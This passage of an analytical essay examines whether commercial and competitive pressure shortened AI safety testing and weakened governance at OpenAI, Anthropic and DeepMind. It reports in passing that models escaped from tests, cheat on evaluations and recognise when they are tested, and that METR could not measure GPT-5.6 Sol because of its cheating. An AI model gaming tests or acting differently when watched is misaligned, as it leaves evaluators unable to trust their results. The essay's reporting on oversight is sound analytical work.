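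Employees told the newspaper that they had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers dismissed them or acted too slowly. Outside security researchers, who gave their names, described similar treatment. In July the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a way to break into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation said his report of a flaw that exposed users' chat logs sat unaddressed until he contacted people he knew at the company.

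No launch depended on either report, so a deadline doesn't explain the slow response. OpenAI may have neglected security generally, as fast-growing companies often do. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security said OpenAI's defences were what he would expect from a laboratory that had focused "more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". Kokotajlo called the failures "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, although he thought its competitors were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests. OpenAI's rivals have similar commercial reasons to hurry, so if OpenAI was worse, something else must be part of the cause.

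OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported and had slowed some development to strengthen security. The New York Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit is a reason for some caution about the newspaper's choice of story, but less about its account of emails its reporters had read.

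### What outside testers get

Developers also let a few outside organisations test models before release. In July 2026, after the attacks, some of these testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to test a model (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several often had to share one connection with a usage limit, which they reached before they could test the model thoroughly.

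Safety tests were also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder cybersecurity test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models work without human help, said models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is testing them.

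Chan thought that testing windows were short and access was limited because companies admit testers voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who complains publicly may not get access to the next model, so the silence of other testers is weak evidence that they have enough time.

Commercial pressure could explain some of these complaints. A company short of computing capacity loses sales when it gives chips to testers, although a handful of testers would use very little of that capacity. The price of software flaws and the models' cheating would be just as much of a problem for a government laboratory.

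METR (2026) could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol that June because the model cheated on its tests, and more time would not have solved this problem. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. METR instead concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so it relied partly on the company it was checking.

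OpenAI had given METR unusually deep access, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version without safety filters. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR said the review had changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat such work as formal oversight.

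Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even lengthy testing of a finished model comes too late, because that year's incidents arose earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and so does Amodei.

Altman promised such access in September, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but said they fell short of Altman's promise. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot, possibly too far for a firm finding. An evaluator inside a company can learn its trade secrets, so the company has a commercial reason to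 limit access even when no launch is near.

Governments can also reduce testers' access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests models before release, reportedly could not examine Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had asked both companies to let American officials test them first. If the report is right, the institute lost access because of national rivalry, regardless of what the companies wanted.

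### How long the windows were

The comparison between six months for GPT-4 and days for o3 suggests a steep decline. The windows that developers and outside testers have disclosed since then do not show a steady trend. These come from miclchen:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
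| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
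| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had about three weeks to test o3, although the Financial Times reported that testers had a few days. The newspaper's sources may have been other testers or may have been describing particular versions of the model. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR still found its time short and said that more work would probably have produced higher scores. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most serious risks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 was tested for that long, and only counting from the day METR got access.

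Despite Anthropic's reputation for caution, its testing windows were no longer than OpenAI's. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because designing the right experiments would have taken too long. The list covers only disclosed windows, and a company that gave testers two days had little reason to disclose it.

### Other reasons for short tests

OpenAI's main defence is automation. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reports. This is plausible because AI can now do some of the checking. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating during METR's tests.

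But automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of. Testers found dangerous abilities in GPT-4 only after two months of work, according to Windows Central. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run one expensive kind of test only on older, less capable models. The test involves training a model further on specialist material, such as biology, to see what a malicious user could turn it into. Automation can explain faster testing, but not why OpenAI didn't run this test on its newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires the test and that it documents its methods openly.

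Testing intermediate versions of a model throughout training might also make the final testing window less important, because it leaves less to do at the end. A former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to rely on tests of these versions, because the released product can differ from them. OpenAI says the versions it tested were almost identical to the final models.

Smaller updates may also need less testing. GPT-4 was a large advance on its predecessor, while developers now release new versions every few months. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5 and spent two weeks on it instead of three. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI made a similar argument when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that its own o3 and o4-mini were better on many benchmarks. This explanation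 fits some of the record but not o1-preview, which METR had for only six days even though it was OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

A shortage of evaluators probably contributes. The same few organisations test models from several companies, and those companies release more models than they used to. But developers know months ahead that they will need testers, so a developer that wanted a full assessment could give them an early version sooner, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

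Most of the witnesses are anonymous, but this matters less because companies have often confirmed the basic facts. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o's testing took a single week, and Anthropic described AISI's access to one of its 2025 models as "fairly short notice". The companies dispute whether the time was enough. A stronger reason for doubt is that testers who were satisfied with their testing time had no reason to call a journalist, so the complaints can't be used to estimate how common rushed testing is.

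### Money, rivals or neither

Only the accounts of Bing chat and Bard tie the haste directly to money. Schillace wrote about winning a market, and Google was protecting its search business. Even so, the threat to that business came from a rival, and Google's owners had tolerated years of caution when it faced no such threat.

The reports on o3 mention only rivals as a source of pressure. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* notes that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, but doesn't link the money to the shortened tests. OpenAI might have hurried to justify that valuation, but having just raised the money, it also had less need than usual to impress investors right away.

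Witnesses to GPT-4o's testing and to the 2026 emails blame a release date but don't explain why it was set. Releasing a product that customers pay for is a commercial act, but a date alone is weak evidence of a profit motive, since Musk was already setting deadlines for OpenAI when it was a charity.

There is no evidence that either money or rivalry shortened safety testing for Gemini 2.5 Pro. ChatGPT's new image mode drew attention away from the model, according to Transformer, but there is no testimony that Google hurried because of it. Google published its account of the tests late, but there is no evidence that it skipped any. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in 2024, Nolan reports. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

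Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that detailed reports follow once a family of models is generally available. Google had called this release a preview, as it had called Bard an experiment. Both labels let Google release a model to the public before it met the company's usual standard for a finished product. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it.

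In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to evaluate its safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The White House was reportedly worried about the model's cyberattack capabilities. This was the year's clearest case of a longer testing window, and it too had nothing to do with customers or competitors. OpenAI was willing to miss a date when a government asked, though its executives had told employees that the schedule came first.

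## Whether company structures and promises hold back commercial pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to make restraint possible without waiting for a government to ask for it. OpenAI limited what its investors could earn. Both companies gave people who owned no shares power over the board, and both published promises about when they would hold a model back. Most of these measures have since been tested, usually after restraint had become expensive.

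### OpenAI's cap on returns

In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a charity, created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing and pay staff in equity. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, later ones less, and anything above the limit would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the new arm. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

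OpenAI's cap on investor returns could weaken only one reason to hurry, the prospect of ever larger profits. Investors who had reached the cap had no reason to accept extra danger for more profit, but those below it still gained from every rise in the company's value and wanted the next model as soon as any other shareholder would. The cap might therefore have mattered in the last stage of a race to AGI, with trillions of dollars at stake, but it did little to slow a launch in an ordinary year. OpenAI also needed as much money as before. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and reportedly about $10 billion more in 2023.

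OpenAI abolished its cap on investor returns in 2025. Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition is a fair reason, because investors who face a limit at one company and none at its rivals will prefer the rivals. But investors had also applied pressure directly, since that spring's $40 billion funding round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year.

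### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money for shareholders, so they were formally free to put safety first. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned five days later, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

Nobody legally overruled the directors who dismissed Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his return to a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors could have kept control of OpenAI, but they risked losing most of its staff. Many employees also had an immediate financial reason to want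 Altman back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, treats the episode as an example of a general weakness. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way a company can end up less scrupulous than its shareholders would like. Suppose a company refuses to pollute, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers its shareholders 10% more than their shares are worth. Someone who owns a millionth of the company and hates pollution will probably still sell, because refusing would cost her the 10% and would hardly affect whether the bid succeeds. If every shareholder reasons this way, the bid succeeds even if most of them would have voted against it.

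The Harvard Law Review article argues that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to a similar drift. Both companies depend on investors for money and computing, and on the few people who can build frontier models. Either group can pressure a company regardless of its charter.

By the same logic, an OpenAI employee who privately agreed with the board still had reason to sign the letter. One signature among 700 would hardly change whether Altman returned, but an employee who stayed at a collapsing company would lose a great deal. The near-unanimous letter is therefore weak evidence of what the staff thought of the directors. Employees also had reasons besides money to sign, since many admired Altman and the board had told them almost nothing. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter and said he regretted his part in it.

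It is also unclear how much the directors were acting to defend safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because inaccurate information about safety could have contributed to the breakdown of trust. Whatever their reasons, the directors could not remove a chief executive whom the staff and the main investor wanted to keep.

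### What the OpenAI Foundation can still do

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control of the business. It abandoned the proposal the following May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. This was the only part of the investors' preferred plan that clearly failed, and it failed because of public officials with legal powers rather than anything OpenAI had designed.

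OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions and halt releases. On paper, this is more power than the 2023 board had, because the committee can stop a release without dismissing anyone.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that the change solved the problem. He told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors, so they could still damage investors. He doesn't expect them to do so soon, because Altman selected the current board and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Fried also thinks that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure lowered its share price when it went public. He is less troubled than other critics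 that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety.

The conversion also left the Foundation more exposed to changes in OpenAI's value. Under the cap, the non-profit received money only after investors had reached their limits, so an ordinary rise or fall in OpenAI's value made little difference to it. It now owns shares like other investors. Its holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cost it roughly $17 billion that it could have given away. People who run a charity usually care about its endowment, even though the directors would not lose that money personally.

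### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders chose the company's structure with OpenAI's problems in mind. TIME reports that during the weekend of Altman's dismissal, investors and clients kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not.

Anthropic's first layer of protection against commercial pressure is its status as a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic has warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities as a result, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The law allows this but does little to require it. Only shareholders with more than a few shares can sue directors for balancing profit against that purpose badly, so a member of the public harmed by a hasty release cannot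 sue on those grounds.

The second layer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes Anthropic's original design, in which the trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that they became responsible for a majority of directors in April 2026. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. One of the five seats is vacant, and the others are held by the head of a health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety.

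Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus added a third layer, which gives the founders a majority of ordinary votes. The company has five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes in detail:

- Class A is what the public can buy. Each share has one vote, but together these shares can never have more than 49.9% of the total.
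- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, however many new shares Anthropic issues.
- Class T is a single share that belongs to the trust. It elects and removes most of the directors.
- Class N has the same financial rights as Class A but no votes, except where the law requires them. Its holders include Amazon and Google.
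- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no financial value and votes only on what Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, calls "specified protections".

The founders vote among themselves on how to use their share, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore decide. Dario Amodei thus needs three allies. If the founders can't reach a majority, for instance because six remain and split evenly, their share generally follows the public shareholders' vote. Public investors, who normally cannot win any vote, would then decide the matter.

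| Decision | Who makes it | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Filling most board seats | The trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Filling the other seats, and most shareholder votes | Any four founders | Nobody, while the founders' share lasts |
| The same votes when the founders have no majority | Public shareholders | Nobody |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | The trust, by replacing directors |
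| Launching a model | Executives | The board |

If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a model too early, they could not order Amodei to wait or dismiss him. They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with others who would vote for a delay. The founders could not outvote the trust on those seats in an ordinary election. But according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, they might join with the employees to curtail the trust's powers, presumably by amending the terms of its share, which have their own conditions for change.

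Replacing directors takes time, and a testing window may last only a week or two. The trust is therefore poorly placed to stop a chief executive from cutting one round of tests short, but it could act if the chief executive kept doing so.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff had no formal say over the board but got their way by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could make the same threat and could also help overrule the guardians by voting.

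*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong from before the listing, warned that the trust's unpublished rules could easily leave it without real power, even if the people who wrote them meant well. At that time, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could abolish the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Outside investors seem to have lost that power, because public investors now have less than half of the ordinary votes and Amazon and Google have almost none. The main risk to the trust has therefore shifted from investors towards the founders.

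The founders' control is not permanent. If the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic buys back the share for nothing, Libnanews reports. The trust would keep its board seats, and the other directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile investor could not replace them all at once. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, describes staggered terms as a takeover defence that most large American companies have given up.

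Investors did not visibly mark down Anthropic's shares for any of this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had suggested that public benefit status might lead some of them to do so, but the offer price was above the planned range. Shares with few votes are common in technology. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, shares in such companies have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Buyers may accept founder control because they expect founders to pursue growth, in which case its popularity is weak evidence that they would tolerate delays.

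### Guardians who make things worse

Fried and Idan Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that guardians with the power to override investors can harm both the investors and the mission. By their count, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's have ever installed such guardians in a for-profit business.

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, and its market value fell by at least $20 billion in the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company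 permanent rights to sell the ice cream, despite the board's decision. It later split off its whole ice-cream business.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. He told Gioino that the directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company, yet Altman is still there, while the directors who cared about safety and several leading safety researchers have left.

Both cases are weaker evidence than they look. Unilever warned of rising costs in the week of the Ben & Jerry's announcement, and its failed bid for another company's consumer business hurt its shares the following January, so the boycott does not account for the whole loss. Nobody knows what OpenAI's directors would have achieved by leaving Altman in place, and they might have kept their seats without having any influence.

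Fried prefers Anthropic's original arrangement because investors could abolish the trust. He says trustees who know this will push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". This would protect investors and keep the trustees from provoking a revolt that ended their own influence. But a trust that retreats whenever investors object strongly will win only the small disputes. It might secure an extra week of testing but fail to prevent the release of a dangerous model worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If safety sometimes requires the larger sacrifice, investors' power to abolish the trust makes the arrangement inadequate, even though Fried thinks that power makes it workable.

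The guardians in these three cases may instead have had too little power. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but not stop Microsoft from hiring the staff, and the board of Ben & Jerry's could refuse a licence but not stop its parent from granting one. Fried's evidence fits this reading about as well as his own, and three companies are too few to decide between them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

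A company can change a published promise more easily than a trust. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The company replaced that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reason was that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument is sincere at least in that Anthropic's founders have made it since they started the company. But Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the condition for a pause will almost never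 be met.

OpenAI had already made one of its promises conditional in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

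This makes some sense. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, keeping the same help out of ChatGPT prevents less harm than it did before. But the rule becomes a problem when several developers adopt it. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 1, OpenAI is at 0.8, and a reckless rival releases a model at 0.3. OpenAI could drop to 0.4 and keep its promise to be safer than the rival. A third company with a similar clause could then cite both to justify lowering its own safeguards. This is roughly the outcome in Polborn's model, where the least restrained competitor determines how reckless everyone is.

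Neither company mentioned revenue. A government laboratory that feared a foreign rival could have written both clauses, so they are better evidence of competitive pressure than of the profit motive. Profit may still have played a part, because companies prefer to give the more respectable reason, and Anthropic would also have lost customers by pausing.

The law does little to stop such changes. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes a justification. Because the law enforces only what companies choose to promise, it also gives them a reason to promise less.

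Anthropic's actions in 2026 did not closely match its promises. In the month it dropped its pledge to pause, it also gave up federal business over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nine months later it delayed its next model by six weeks while Google was releasing new ones. Refusing one customer costs a known amount, as does a short delay whose length the company sets, but the pledge Anthropic dropped could have stopped development for as long as a safety problem remained unsolved.

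### Investors, staff and founders

Investors have the clearest responsibility for the end of OpenAI's profit cap, since they made part of their money conditional on restructuring. But Fried's account of how OpenAI got its structure suggests that the founders may also be responsible. He told Gioino that nobody ever thought its for-profit arm was ideal, and that each version was the best available given the need for funds. OpenAI needed those funds because its leaders had decided to build the largest models. It could have kept its 2015 rules if it had remained a research charity and built smaller ones.

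In 2023 the staff's threat to leave OpenAI was probably decisive in getting Altman reinstated, but it worked only because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Altman's motive was not mainly financial, or at least not directly, because he held no shares in OpenAI at the time. He wanted to run the company, as Musk had in 2017. The board of a national laboratory might meet the same resistance if it dismissed a director the scientists admired and another laboratory was ready to hire them all.

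Anthropic's founders seem the most likely to have driven the change to its policy. Amazon and Google had no ordinary votes they could use to demand it, and there is no public evidence that any investor did demand it. The company had just raised $30 billion, so it was not short of money that month, although it expected to need more. The policy at the time required the board to consult the trust about such changes. The trust either accepted the founders' reasoning or failed to stop them, and it had not yet appointed a majority of the directors.

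The founders have also kept a large financial interest. Together they owned about 10% of Anthropic at the listing, worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $1.9 billion. Each founder still has about 240 million shares. A founder who gave away 80%, as all seven have pledged, would still own about $4 billion worth and would lose $400 million if the price fell 10%. Few people with $4 billion would endanger the world for a little more money, but the same could be said of most chief executives whom critics accuse of greed.

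Founder control protects a company from its investors, which helps safety only when the founders are more careful than the investors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's votes protected him from shareholders who asked for more attention to children's safety. Anthropic's founders may use their power better. If they don't, public shareholders cannot remove them, and the trust can restrain them only as long as they and their employees let it.

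Two people who saw OpenAI's crisis from the inside have since founded their own companies, Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati, briefly OpenAI's chief executive during those five days, with Thinking Machines Lab. According to Fried and Reiter, neither gave outside guardians the power to overrule investors. The founders may have concluded that such guardians don't work or that investors dislike them, or they may simply not have wanted anyone who could dismiss them.

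## OpenAI and DeepMind before they needed revenue

OpenAI made its most demanding safety promise in 2018, when it ran on donations and had no investors who could object. DeepMind spent years inside Google without having to sell anything to the public. Comparing each lab with its earlier self controls for the differences between founders that spoil most comparisons between companies, but not for the enormous changes in AI itself.

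### The promise to stop competing

In its charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It pledged that if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Its example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

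*Racing to the Precipice* uses "enmity" for how much a team minds a rival winning the race. When OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI, and to help it instead, it was claiming to have no enmity towards such a rival. But OpenAI would decide which rivals counted as careful, and its founders had started it because they distrusted DeepMind, the leading lab at the time. Nobody was close to AGI in 2018, so OpenAI did not have to give anything up to make the promise.

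The same charter commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Earlier that year, Musk had told OpenAI's leaders that they were failing relative to Google. OpenAI therefore wanted to lead while it was still a charity with no customers, and would give way only to an organisation it trusted.

The promise remained in place for several years after OpenAI took on investors. When it created its for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would still merge with another organisation to avoid a race, even if that reduced or eliminated its investors' payouts. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited both the promise and the cap on investors' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI abolished the cap in 2025, and the principles it issued in April 2026 leave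 out the promise, Euronews (2026) reports.

Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody had the ring. This is a serious argument against gathering the best developers into one project, which is where the promise could have led. It also suited OpenAI's shareholders. OpenAI had none in 2018, but at the March 2026 valuation, a merger that paid them nothing would have cost them $852 billion.

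### Nine months for GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model because people might use it maliciously, and would publish a much smaller one instead.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The first was 8% of the size of the full model and the second about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. A half-size version followed in August and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse, and selected research institutions studied the full model.

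Other developers briefly withheld models too. OpenAI recorded that Hugging Face had decided against releasing the large GPT-2, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had kept back the large versions of GROVER, a similar model. After August, however, others published models bigger than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give other researchers an example of a complete staged release. Six years later, OpenAI made some of its safeguards depend on what rivals did.

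OpenAI gave up little by withholding GPT-2. It had no customers waiting for the model, and the announcement brought it a great deal of attention, which a young laboratory needs. While the staged release was still under way, OpenAI opened its for-profit arm in March and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July, but neither step visibly hurried the remaining stages.

### The computing bill

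In March 2019, OpenAI said it wanted investors because it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. It had decided to grow much faster than planned because, it said, the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power. Microsoft's $1 billion investment was "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need, according to *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019).

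At that point OpenAI employed about 100 people, divided between capabilities, safety and policy. It said it would create the most value by developing technology rather than commercial products, and it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Fifteen months later it started selling access to GPT-3, its first commercial product.

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights but never GPT-3's. Keeping a model on its own computers lets a developer cut off people who abuse it and charge everyone else, so this choice doesn't reveal whether safety or revenue mattered more. OpenAI had predicted in its charter that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's size and training, citing competition as well as safety.

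OpenAI's bills were so large because it wanted to be at the frontier, and to pay them it needed investors and then customers. A donor willing to pay for the computers could have removed that need, and DeepMind had something close to such a donor.

### DeepMind inside Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Its early investors included Musk, Peter Thiel's venture fund and Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first funding round. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board as a condition of the sale. DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on the board.

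Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of AI by gathering the best developers in a single team, according to *Book review*, an online review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, heard the lab's plans and then helped to start a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis was angry because he had invited them in good faith.

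DeepMind's early premise was that its staff would do research without worrying about making money, according to Sifted. Google covered its losses. DeepMind has reported profits since 2020, but much of its revenue comes from selling services to other parts of Alphabet, so its profits are poor evidence of outside demand.

DeepMind chose projects that would impress other scientists. Hassabis told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that games had been "the perfect proving ground" for new algorithms. The most famous example was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used its second version, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

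AlphaGo and AlphaFold did not have to earn revenue, but AlphaGo played a champion in public and AlphaFold won an international competition in protein prediction. Hassabis evidently wanted to win even before DeepMind had anything to sell. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby says that Hassabis's critics say he is so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission, though Mallaby considers this normal for successful founders.

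DeepMind's founders wanted independence from Google and a legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control powerful AI, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Suleyman got Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards independence, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the lab go. In 2021 Hassabis told his staff that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work.

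An independent DeepMind would probably have faced the same pressures as OpenAI. Karpathy estimated that the lab's operating expenses, excluding computing, were about $250 million in 2016, and in early 2018 he guessed that it was spending about $500 million a year. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted about two years, after which the lab would have needed other investors or customers. Because Google owned DeepMind, the founders did not have control, but they also did not have to sell products.

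### Why the chatbots stayed inside

DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow in a September 2022 paper but did not open it to the public. Its parent was just as reluctant. Fortune (2023) reports that four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Google's Zoubin Ghahramani said in an interview that it would not be responsible to let people produce text and images in bulk without controls. Google had not yet lost the lead, so he wasn't making excuses for falling behind.

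In its antitrust case against Google, the US Department of Justice argued that the company had been far ahead in generative AI but held the technology back for fear of losing its search monopoly, according to Fortune (2023). It cited how quickly Google launched AI tools after Microsoft launched its own. The department had to show harm to consumers, so it had a reason to interpret Google's caution as self-interest.

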